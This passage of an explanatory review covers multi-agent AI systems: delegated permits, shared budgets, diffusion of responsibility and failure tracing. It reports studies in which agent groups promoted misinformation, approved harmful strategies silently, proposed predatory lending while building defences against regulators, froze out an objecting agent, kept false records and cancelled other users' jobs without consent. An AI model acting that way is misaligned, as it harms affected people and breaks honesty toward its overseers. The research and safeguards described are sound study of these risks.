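The proof also covers permission attenuation only in part. It guarantees that the chain starts with a person who has the necessary right, but it does not require each agent along the chain to have that right. A planner without access to a document could therefore have a subagent with access, as long as Alice has access herself. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of attenuation to future work.

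### Permits that carry their own history

A central database is less practical when agents belong to different companies. The alternative is an access token, a signed digital permit unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads. OAuth, the most widely used standard for such permits, lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Its Token Exchange extension can also list the agents that a request has passed through. But *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) points out that the system receiving the permit considers only the current agent. The earlier names serve as history and don't limit what that agent may do.

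Asor proposes a format in which each permit contains the allowed operations, any numerical limits, an expiry time, its position in the chain and a digital fingerprint of the permit it came from. The fingerprint prevents an agent from attaching its permit to a different, broader one. Before a tool acts, the checking software verifies every signature and fingerprint, confirms that no permit is broader than the one before it, and checks the chain's depth, the expiry times and any cancellations. If the orchestrator's permit caps refunds at $100 and the subagent's permit has no cap, the software rejects the chain, because a missing limit would mean unlimited refunds. The agent must also prove that it holds the secret key for the last permit.

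The software can do nearly all of this without contacting a central server, which is useful for agents that act quickly or across companies, but revocation is slower. If the software checks a saved list of cancelled permits, it may accept one cancelled a minute ago. *AGENTCAP* (2026) avoids relying on old results by rechecking each link for revocation every time. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes cancelling a whole chain in real time, which Asor describes as the online counterpart to his own method. Without a connection, the main protection is a short permit lifetime. If permits last five minutes, a cancelled agent can continue for five minutes at most.

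Giving a subagent a narrow permit also doesn't cancel the broader permit it came from. In June 2026, a reviewer named Neil asked on the OAuth mailing list what would stop an agent from reusing one of the broader permits in the chain. Asor answered that permits are short-lived and that a stolen permit is useless without its owner's secret key. But the orchestrator still holds the broader permit and can misuse it.

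In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) builds a working version of a similar chain. It can end with a signed record of the result, its cost and whether anyone verified it, much like the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues propose. The software rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests. In a trial with real agents, it added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time.

These permits all depend on knowing which agent holds them. An ordinary account suits a person or a permanent service, but software can copy an agent or start a hundred subagents and delete them minutes later. In Prakash's system, a temporary subagent can use its own public key as its name, so it needs no registration. The key shows that requests come from the same key holder, but not which model is running or whether someone has replaced it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) therefore propose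 combining the key with a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour and a link to a responsible person.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

Commonly used developer tools still lack much of this. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. None has built-in limits on what one agent may delegate to another, so developers have to add their own. The researchers tested only LangGraph, using a scripted agent, and read the code of the other two.

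They also found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, offers partial protection. Its authorization rules build on OAuth and tie each permit to a particular server, but they don't narrow authority at each handoff or trace it back through a chain of agents. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version from July, makes these rules optional. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them, but the scan predates the current rules, so it doesn't show how many servers follow them now.

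To show what better limits could achieve, Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that checks every tool request against the agent's permit. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions with the program. Without it, the subagent received all of the main agent's rights and could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulation. The result confirms that narrow permits limit the damage, but it does not measure how much damage occurs in practice. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells such a product.

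*AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace an agent's authority back to a person. The proposals by Asor, Niyikiza and Sweeney are still Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the organisation that sets internet standards. No working group has adopted Niyikiza's draft, which expires on 17 December 2026 unless he renews it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has more industry backing, with contributors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, but it is also a draft.

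The US government is also at an early stage. Its standards agency, NIST, published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is planning a project to demonstrate possible solutions. Most of the proposals call for authority to narrow along a chain, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

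### Eight subagents and a $500 limit

Even a perfect system of narrowing permits would not keep the seller's refunds within $500. Suppose the orchestrator divides the 40 complaints among eight subagents and allows each to spend $100. Every subagent has less authority than the orchestrator, so every link obeys the rule of attenuation. Together, however, the subagents can spend

8 × $100 = $800

Eight subagents with a $100 limit each will exceed the seller's $500 limit if they spend more than $62.50 each on average. If each subagent then passes its $100 limit to three more agents, those 24 agents could spend $2,400, even though no agent passed on a higher limit than its own. A limit on delegation depth could prevent this second round of delegation, but it wouldn't stop the first eight subagents from overspending.

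The total can be even higher if the $100 limit applies to each payment. Niyikiza's permits can restrict the amount in a request, but not how often an agent makes it, so a subagent could issue one $100 refund after another. Prakash's chain includes a budget, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that it is a ceiling for each permit, not a running balance. Even a single agent needs a running total, and with several agents, someone also has to make sure that all their payments count toward the same total.

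The simplest solution is to check the division before work starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses a rule that, for the shop, becomes

c + b₁ + b₂ + … + b₈ ≤ $500

where c is what the orchestrator spends itself and b₁ to b₈ are the subagents' budgets. Eight budgets of $100 fail this test, while eight of $62.50 pass if the orchestrator spends nothing.

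The software also has to enforce the budgets. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested a similar rule in 50 runs with three agents, and the division of the budget never broke the rule. But in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A small overrun in computing costs may be acceptable, but the software needs to check a refund limit before each payment.

Equal shares are safe but inflexible. A subagent with $62.50 can't approve a justified $80 refund, even if the other seven have spent nothing. A shared balance of $500 solves this but brings back the problem of simultaneous changes. If $40 remains and two subagents read the balance at the same moment, both may pay $40, bringing the total to $540. The software must therefore lock the balance while it reserves the money, and let the subagent pay only after the money is reserved.

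A lost message can cause the same overspend. Suppose the shop has paid out $460 and a subagent reserves the last $40. The subagent sends the payment request but receives no answer. After a minute, the software assumes that the payment failed and returns the $40 to the balance. Another subagent spends it, and then the original payment goes through. The shop has again paid $540, although each step seemed reasonable.

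Zhu and Wang's method keeps the money reserved until the payment system confirms whether the payment went through. If the outcome is never confirmed, the $40 stays reserved. Each request also carries a fixed identifier, so a repeated message doesn't cause a second payment. They tested the method with simulated crashes, lost connections and duplicate messages, and it kept spending within the limit. They did not test it in a live payment service.

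They also prove that agents cut off from one another risk overspending if they can all draw on the same unassigned money. Any money an agent must be able to spend while disconnected has to be reserved for it alone. The seller could combine the two approaches by giving each subagent $40 in advance, $320 in total, and keeping $180 in a shared reserve. A subagent that loses its connection to the reserve could still refund one $40 lamp, but a subagent with an $80 claim would first have to request another $40 from the reserve. The total would stay within $500 as long as every refund passed through a payment system that checked the reservation.

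## Who is responsible for the combined result

Software can hold eight subagents to a total of $500 because it can add up their payments. Other goals are harder to divide. Suppose the seller wants buyers with the same damage to get the same refund. Each subagent may settle its own five complaints sensibly while the shop as a whole pays some buyers twice as much as others. Someone has to check the combined result and have the power to change it. (Legal responsibility, which falls on people and companies, is a separate question.)

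Groups of people often fail to take responsibility for a combined result because each member leaves to the others a problem that they would have handled alone. This is called diffusion of responsibility. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a cry for help that seemed to come from an injured person nearby. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Diffusion of Responsibility*, 85% of the people who thought nobody else had heard it went to help, and people who thought others had heard it too were less likely to help.

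### A program that promoted false news

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with groups on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles with many views and little misinformation. In one run, an agent in the group wrote a program description that listed limiting misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Misinformation made up 88% of the group's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The average gap on this task was much smaller, at about 14 percentage points.

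Review didn't reliably catch such problems. In another run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

In ten of the tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals based on cases that US regulators had pursued. One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from borrowers who often refinance or pay late fees, many of whom were poor or belonged to minorities. An agent working alone refused to target these people and suggested fairer loans. A group of agents proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the plan against regulators. In some groups, when an agent objected by email, the others did not answer and then stopped writing to it.

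Refusals received top marks for ethics, so more frequent refusals could explain part of the single agents' higher scores. Excluding refusals reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.1 only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also gave the groups lower marks.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a hospital task but stayed the same on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. However, neither model provides a clear test of how working in a group affects ethical conduct, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and groups running on GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

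### One manager and eight programmers

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap and tested ways to close it. In their basic group, a manager agent divides a programming project into eight parts, one for each coding agent. All nine agents run on the same model and share a folder of files. The manager has no tools for editing the files, and the coders cannot message one another.

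Srinivasan and colleagues compared the groups with a single agent that did the whole project. They also ran a second single agent, with two extra sentences in its instructions making it responsible for the system's safety. Some of their remedies add similar wording to a group's instructions, so this second agent helps separate the effect of the wording from the effect of reorganizing the group. The target for the groups was the range between the two single agents' scores, widened to allow for statistical uncertainty. The experiment covered five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each combination of model and design.

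One project was a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. In the test, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

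(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it will miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

The other project was a news recommender like the one in the earlier study. At most 5% of its 50 recommendations could be misinformation, and they had to attract at least five million views. But only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so a full list would contain at least 10% misinformation. The 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. A full list therefore couldn't meet either goal, even if the agents ignored the other.

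The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the percentage of recommended articles that are genuine. The table shows how many percentage points lower the basic group's average score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
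| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or of the same group on a different task, to predict how a group will behave.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

To prevent a dangerous result, some agent has to run the finished program on real patient records, notice that it sends people with sepsis home, and repair it. A coder that tests only its own part may never see the failure. A coder that sees the failure may ignore it, argue that it needs no repair, or leave the repair to another agent.

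Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, discovered harm or tried to fix it. It had to support each finding with a quotation. A group got credit if any one of its nine agents did these things, which gave it more chances than a single agent working alone. Even so, groups running on Mythos Preview tested the program and discovered harm less often than the single agent did. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it.

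The next step was to estimate how much of the sepsis gap these behaviours account for. Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than the basic groups. In a regression that compared runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference fell to 3.9 points. The share of the gap associated with the three behaviours is therefore

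(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, but it does not prove that 84% of the gap would disappear if groups tested and repaired their programs as single agents do. The researchers assigned the designs at random but only observed the behaviours, so clearer tasks from some managers might have caused both more testing and better programs. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final score before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgments even though it had to supply quotations.

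On the news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The basic groups discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis project. Most of the news gap therefore needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues found a possible one. Single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while groups usually left the safeguards out. The requirement may have been lost when the manager divided the work.

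Discussion can hardly explain the gap, because the coders in the basic group had no way to discuss anything with each other. When models can discuss, the discussion can overturn their individual preferences, as Flint et al. found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026).

### Which remedies worked

Many obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the agents a group chat, which helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on the sepsis project but not Opus 4.6. The researchers also tried review by a separate reviewer for each coder, by the other coders and by the manager. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

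Two other remedies did better. One is a designated safety lead, a coder who is responsible for making sure the finished system meets the safety goal and may change any file to do so. The other is a safety document that sets out the requirements for the whole system, which the manager writes before dividing the work and gives to every coder. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the basic group, in percentage points.

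| Design | Sepsis, Mythos Preview | Sepsis, all five models | News, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +59.5 | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +54.2 | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +53.5 | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +84.2 | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably. On the sepsis project, it brought the groups into the target range and also helped in the worst tenth of runs. On the news recommender, it brought the groups within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The lead alone had almost no effect on the news recommender and did not help Opus 4.1 on the sepsis project.

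The two measures seem to work differently. A lead made groups more likely to test and repair the finished sepsis program. The document had no such effect, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious when working on their own parts.

### Authority over the whole

An agent can know the safety goal and still leave a failure alone because the faulty code belongs to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a group needs both awareness of the goal and authority to pursue it. One unsuccessful remedy helps show why. It required coders to report safety concerns to the manager, which was responsible for deciding what to do but couldn't edit the files.

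In the other, every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was free to fix a problem in any part. All eight had awareness and authority, yet this did not close the gap on the sepsis project. It probably also matters that one identifiable agent holds the responsibility, because eight agents with the same duty can each expect another to run the test. Research on people suggests the same. HCEO's *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016) reports economists' advice that organizations should give their members individual responsibility.

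In the shop, the orchestrator could send all eight subagents a written rule that equal damage means an equal refund. One agent would then compare complete cases from different subagents and have the power to hold back or correct a payment.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried their remedies on the ten consulting tasks, using a group of eleven equals and a group of twelve in which a partner delegated through four managers. An ethics lead had authority over the whole group and was outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, a group with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a safety document raised the score further. Opus 4.7 showed some gaps between groups and single agents, and the other models showed smaller gaps.

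These comparisons leave out runs that produced no proposal. For a single Sonnet 4.6 agent told to put business first, the analysis excluded 124 of 150 runs. If many of those were refusals, the remaining 26 make the single agent look less ethical than it was.

### One agent for each user

All of these groups worked for one client, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people who share a scarce resource. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. Either a single coordinator served everyone, or each researcher had a separate agent that could message the others. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the separate agents achieved 30%.

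When group size rose from four agents to sixteen, the share that did anything at all fell from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The pattern in both models looks much like the behavior of the bystanders in Darley and Latané's experiment. It differs from the usual worry that agents will overuse a shared resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, describes agents that each draw freely on a shared credit until it runs out. Even with many agents idle, though, the groups wasted much of the budget on jobs that they did not finish.

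Paliskara and colleagues suggest that nobody took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude groups improved the results at every group size. When the lead had instructions to rank the jobs by value, groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but groups of sixteen did not.

A lead was less useful in another simulation, where four programmers each wanted a software fix released before a deadline but there was not enough testing capacity for all four. In the hardest version, adding a lead without guidance lowered Opus 5's result from 65% to 38% of the best plan. When the group had the release manager's order of priority and a lead that immediately dropped the lowest-priority fix, it reached 95%. Agents that knew the order but had no lead did just as well, at 97%, though these two figures come from only five runs each.

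In a third simulation, agents arranged group meals and trips, and often paid before reading a message that contained another user's request. When the researchers repeated the failed runs without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of them. Letting only a lead agent pay made little difference, with the request honoured in 47%. A lead can settle priorities, but it still has to read a message to act on it. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%.

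A good result is also harder to define when agents work for different users. In the computing simulation, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher. A lead agent that maximizes the group's total may likewise sacrifice one person's work, so the users need to agree on priorities first, or someone with authority over all of them needs to set them.

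### Blame for a shared decision

Diffusion of responsibility also has a formal meaning that concerns blame. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible in this sense. For example, suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

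Suppose the shop requires the refunds agent and then the orchestrator to approve a large refund. If both approve a bad refund, both are responsible, because either could have blocked it. If the refunds agent rejects a justified refund, neither is responsible in this sense. The refunds agent could not have guaranteed the payment, because the orchestrator might have refused it, and the orchestrator never got to decide. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*.

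They prove that any procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events reaches a point where one agent can choose any of the outcomes alone. With only two agents, one of them must have this power from the start. An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion, however. Congress can always decide the fate of a bill alone, by rejecting it at once or by overriding a veto, yet responsibility for a failed bill can still be shared. In the shop, the obvious way to avoid diffusion is to let one agent decide alone, but that removes the second check, which may be worth keeping even if blame is shared.

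The proof assumes that agents act in turn and know everything that happened before, so it does not cover a secret ballot or eight coders working at the same time. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the theorem does not predict their results, because they measured whether agents act to prevent harm, not who could be blamed for it. Two approvers may share the blame for a bad refund even if both examined it carefully, and an agent with sole authority may fail to check even though it would be the only one to blame.

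### Objections to a safety lead

The direct evidence for combining a lead with a document comes from Claude models only. *Aligning AI Teams* shares all four of its authors with the earlier study by Shen and colleagues and reuses its data, so the two studies are not independent. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post, offers some outside support from one small, informal experiment. In it, a group of agents drifted into keeping false records while a single agent in the same scenario did not, and the agents were reluctant to go beyond their job descriptions.

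The conflict between the goals also makes the scores harder to interpret. A program that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score but costs $4,000 per patient. With Mythos Preview, groups that had a lead and a document caught about 25 percentage points more sepsis cases than the default single agent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the hospital can spend. In a real project, the agents should probably tell the client that the goals conflict and ask which one to relax, but doing so wouldn't raise their scores here. The experiments also don't show how large the gap is when a group can meet both goals.

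Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent is often right to stay within its assigned task. An agent that rewrites other agents' files whenever it sees a problem may break something it doesn't understand, and narrow permissions exist partly to prevent this. A designer can keep most agents within their limits and still require them to report problems to the one agent allowed to act on them.

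That agent then becomes a single point of failure. It may share the other agents' blind spots, and an attacker who manipulates it gains access to every file. It may also have too little influence. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* points out that safety teams raised concerns before the *Challenger* and *Columbia* shuttle disasters, but others ignored them. The safety lead in the experiment is less exposed to this problem because it can repair the program itself.

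A designer can rely less on the lead by adding a test that the lead cannot change. For the sepsis program, ordinary code could run the finished version on records with known diagnoses and block its release if it missed too many cases. The hospital would have to set the limit on missed cases.

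## Tracing a result back through many agents

A final test can block a dangerous sepsis program, but the developers still need a trace of the run to find out which of the nine agents went wrong. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the agent, step and instruction that led to it. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run.

### Six events in the shop

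A single agent's trace is a sequence of events. When several agents work together, their trace is a graph that links each event to the earlier events it depended on. Two events have no fixed order if neither depends on the other.

Suppose the seller writes, "25% off the $40 lamp this week, and refund the difference to anyone who bought one yesterday." The sale price should be $30. The orchestrator passes on the seller's exact words, and the agents share a price record.

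| Event | Agent | What the agent used | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The seller's instruction | Gave the pricing, sales and refunds agents their tasks |
| 2 | Pricing agent | Its task from event 1 | Misread "25% off" as "$25 off" and entered a price of $15 |
| 3 | Sales agent | Its task from event 1 and the price from event 2 | Listed the lamp at $15 |
| 4 | Refunds agent | Its task from event 1 and the price from event 2 | Refunded $25 to a buyer who had paid $40 |
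| 5 | Sales agent | The listing from event 3 | Confirmed an order for ten lamps at $15 each |
| 6 | Orchestrator | The results of events 4 and 5 | Told the seller that the sale was going well |

The shop loses $15 on each of the ten lamps and refunds $15 too much, for a total of $165.

The refund in event 4 could have happened before the listing, between the listing and the order, or after the order. A log shows only one of these sequences, and if it lists the refund before the order, a reader might wrongly conclude that the refund influenced the order. The tracing method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore stores both the dependencies between events and the sequence in which they happened. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) instead compares the logs of several successful runs to infer which steps can happen in either order. This works only if the sequence of steps varies enough from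 run to run.

The trace also needs to link each action to whoever assigned the task and to the data the agent read. The sales and refunds agents got their tasks from the orchestrator and never exchanged a message with the pricing agent. If the trace only shows who assigned each task, both wrong actions lead back to event 1, where nothing went wrong. The links to the data lead to event 2.

*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) describes how to assemble the first kind of link. Each subagent builds its own trace, and the agent that called it attaches the finished trace at the point of the call. This requires no central recorder, and the structure stays intact even if some agents fail. But each event has exactly one parent, so the structure cannot show that the report in event 6 draws on two results. The tool in *AgentTrails* (2026) adds the second kind of link by turning a chronological log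 into a graph of which step used which output. It looks for exact reuse first and uses a language model for unclear cases. The graph distinguishes links found through exact reuse from those the language model only suggested.

### What each record needs

The table shows what a useful record of event 3 would contain.

| Field | In the record of event 3 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent identifiers | Run 812, task from event 1 | Which events belong together and who assigned the task |
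| Agent and version | Sales agent, version 2.1 | Whether a change to the agent caused the problem |
| Instruction received | The exact text of the task | Whether the agent misread a good instruction or followed a bad one |
| Data read | A price of $15, written in event 2 | Where a wrong value came from |
| Action | Change the lamp's listed price to $15 | What the agent tried to do |
| Authority used | A permit to edit listings, issued by the orchestrator | Whether the agent was entitled to act |
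| Output | The marketplace's confirmation | Whether the action took effect |
| Time | 10:02:14 | The order in which events happened |

The log must contain the price as the agent read it, because someone may have corrected the price record since. It must also contain the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that one draft internet standard requires a record of the requested action but not of these details, so a log could show that an agent sent a document without showing where it went.

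*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record more, including plans the agent rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions. It makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping different agents' records consistent. When a seller's agent negotiates with a buyer's agent, there is no common orchestrator, so the two sides need to agree on shared identifiers beforehand.

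A single agent needs almost all of these fields too, but its records are much easier to connect.

### What current tools record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can point to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent and for calling one, and tool calls have their own span. A span can include the agent's identifier, name and version, as well as the conversation, model, data source and number of tokens used.

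Instructions and messages are optional and, according to the conventions, may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, a developer may therefore see that the pricing agent ran, but not that its instruction included "25% off". The agent spans also have no standard field for the authority under which an agent acted, so the developer has to add one.

The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. But monitoring products already use the conventions. Honeycomb, for example, groups the spans of a run by conversation identifier and shows them to developers on a timeline.

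Such tools would record the $15 listing but not stop it. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) observe in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* that existing toolkits and tracing products make diagnosis easier but typically don't enforce rules, such as a requirement that every run end.

### Contracts on a trace

In March 2026, Paduraru and colleagues proposed attaching such rules to the trace itself as "contracts", which are conditions that a program can check automatically. A step contract applies to a single record, while a trace contract applies to a whole run or to the run so far. Each record contains the step number, the agent and its role, a filtered description of the system's state, the action and its result. It also contains links to evidence, the contracts that the software checked, and a verdict listing any broken contracts, how serious each violation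 is and how the system responded.

A run fails if it breaks at least one trace contract:

Fail(τ) = 1 if Iₖ(τ) = 0 for some k

Here τ is the trace, and Iₖ(τ) is 1 if the trace satisfies contract k and 0 if it doesn't. One of the suggested contracts requires progress. It uses a measure of the remaining work, such as

Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries

Unless the run ends, Φ must fall at least once within a set number of steps. If two agents keep passing the same buyer back and forth, Φ stays the same, so the software can detect the loop.

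The framework also checks each action before it takes effect, and the software can allow it, block it or rewrite it, for instance by turning a payment into a request for approval. In the shop, a contract might require the seller's approval for any listing below 70% of the normal price. The correct price of $30 is 75% of the normal $40, so it would pass. The price of $15 is only 37.5%, so the software would stop the sales agent at event 3.

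The first mistake can come before the first broken contract, as it did here when the pricing agent made an error in event 2. The seller could stop the error earlier and prevent the wrong refund by applying the same rule to changes in the price record. But no rule about large discounts would have caught the error if the pricing agent had entered $35.

Paduraru and colleagues suggest finding weak points before customers do by searching for the smallest disturbance that makes a run break a contract, such as an ambiguous phrase, a late reply from a service or a missing field in a result. The developer stores the failing run and repeats it after every change to the system. The proposal includes definitions and measures but no experimental results, so it is not yet clear how many real failures such contracts would catch or how often they would block legitimate work.

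### Finding the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by asking what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. If τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

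Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

In the shop, the run succeeds only if every buyer pays or receives the right amount. Event 1 contains no mistake, which leaves five possible corrections.

| Corrected event | Loss on the ten lamps | Excess refund |
|---|---|---|
| 2: the pricing agent enters $30 | None | None |
| 3: the sales agent lists the lamp at $30 | None | $15 |
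| 4: the refunds agent pays $10 | $150 | None |
| 5: the sales agent refuses the order | None | $15 |
| 6: the orchestrator reports the problem | $150 | $15 |

Only correcting event 2 prevents the whole loss, so the pricing agent's misreading is the decisive error. If nobody had been due a refund, correcting any one of events 2, 3 and 5 would have been enough, and the definition would still select event 2 because it came first.

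The seller would probably notice the problem only in the order or the final report. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes the step where a failure becomes visible from the step that caused it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, add that each further round of interaction can make the original error harder to find.

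*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error as the point at which failure became inevitable, which can put the blame on a different agent. Suppose the orchestrator was supposed to check every new price before other agents used it. The group could then still have recovered after event 2, so the orchestrator's missed check would be the decisive error. The seller would probably want to correct both agents, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer can count only one agent's error as decisive.

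### From outputs to full traces

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agents and steps. The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, do the same in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until they found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error.

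Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and reading step by step worked best for finding the step, with 14.2%. The step result was only slightly better than random guessing, which would have scored about 11.6% on the same average. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful for finding patterns. On the logs of one carefully designed system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, so a developer could learn which agent to improve first even though many individual answers were wrong.

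These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the logs contained only what the agents wrote, not what they received. If a log shows only that the pricing agent reported a price of $15, the agent may have misread "25% off" as "$25 off", or the orchestrator may have mistakenly told it to take off $25. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs.

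The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures from three systems. Its traces include the agents' full inputs, tool results and configurations, and it provides software for rerunning the systems. The most accurate method that didn't rerun the systems was an agent that could search the traces and open individual steps. It identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. When it saw only outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%, so full traces helped most with finding the step.

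Early mistakes were still the hardest to find by reading the traces. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and specialist agents, the method found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

One of the three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software. Chen and colleagues attributed its failures to parts of the agent's program, such as planning or tool use. Step accuracy was 29.6%, almost the same as the 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. The tasks differed and SWE-Agent accounted for only 44 failures, but the figures suggest that finding the decisive step can be just as hard with one agent, even though its trace is easier to put in order.

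Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Replaying a run requires the complete input and settings of every model call and the result of every tool call. Reruns also cost money, so *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trains a small program on earlier replays to predict which events are most worth testing.

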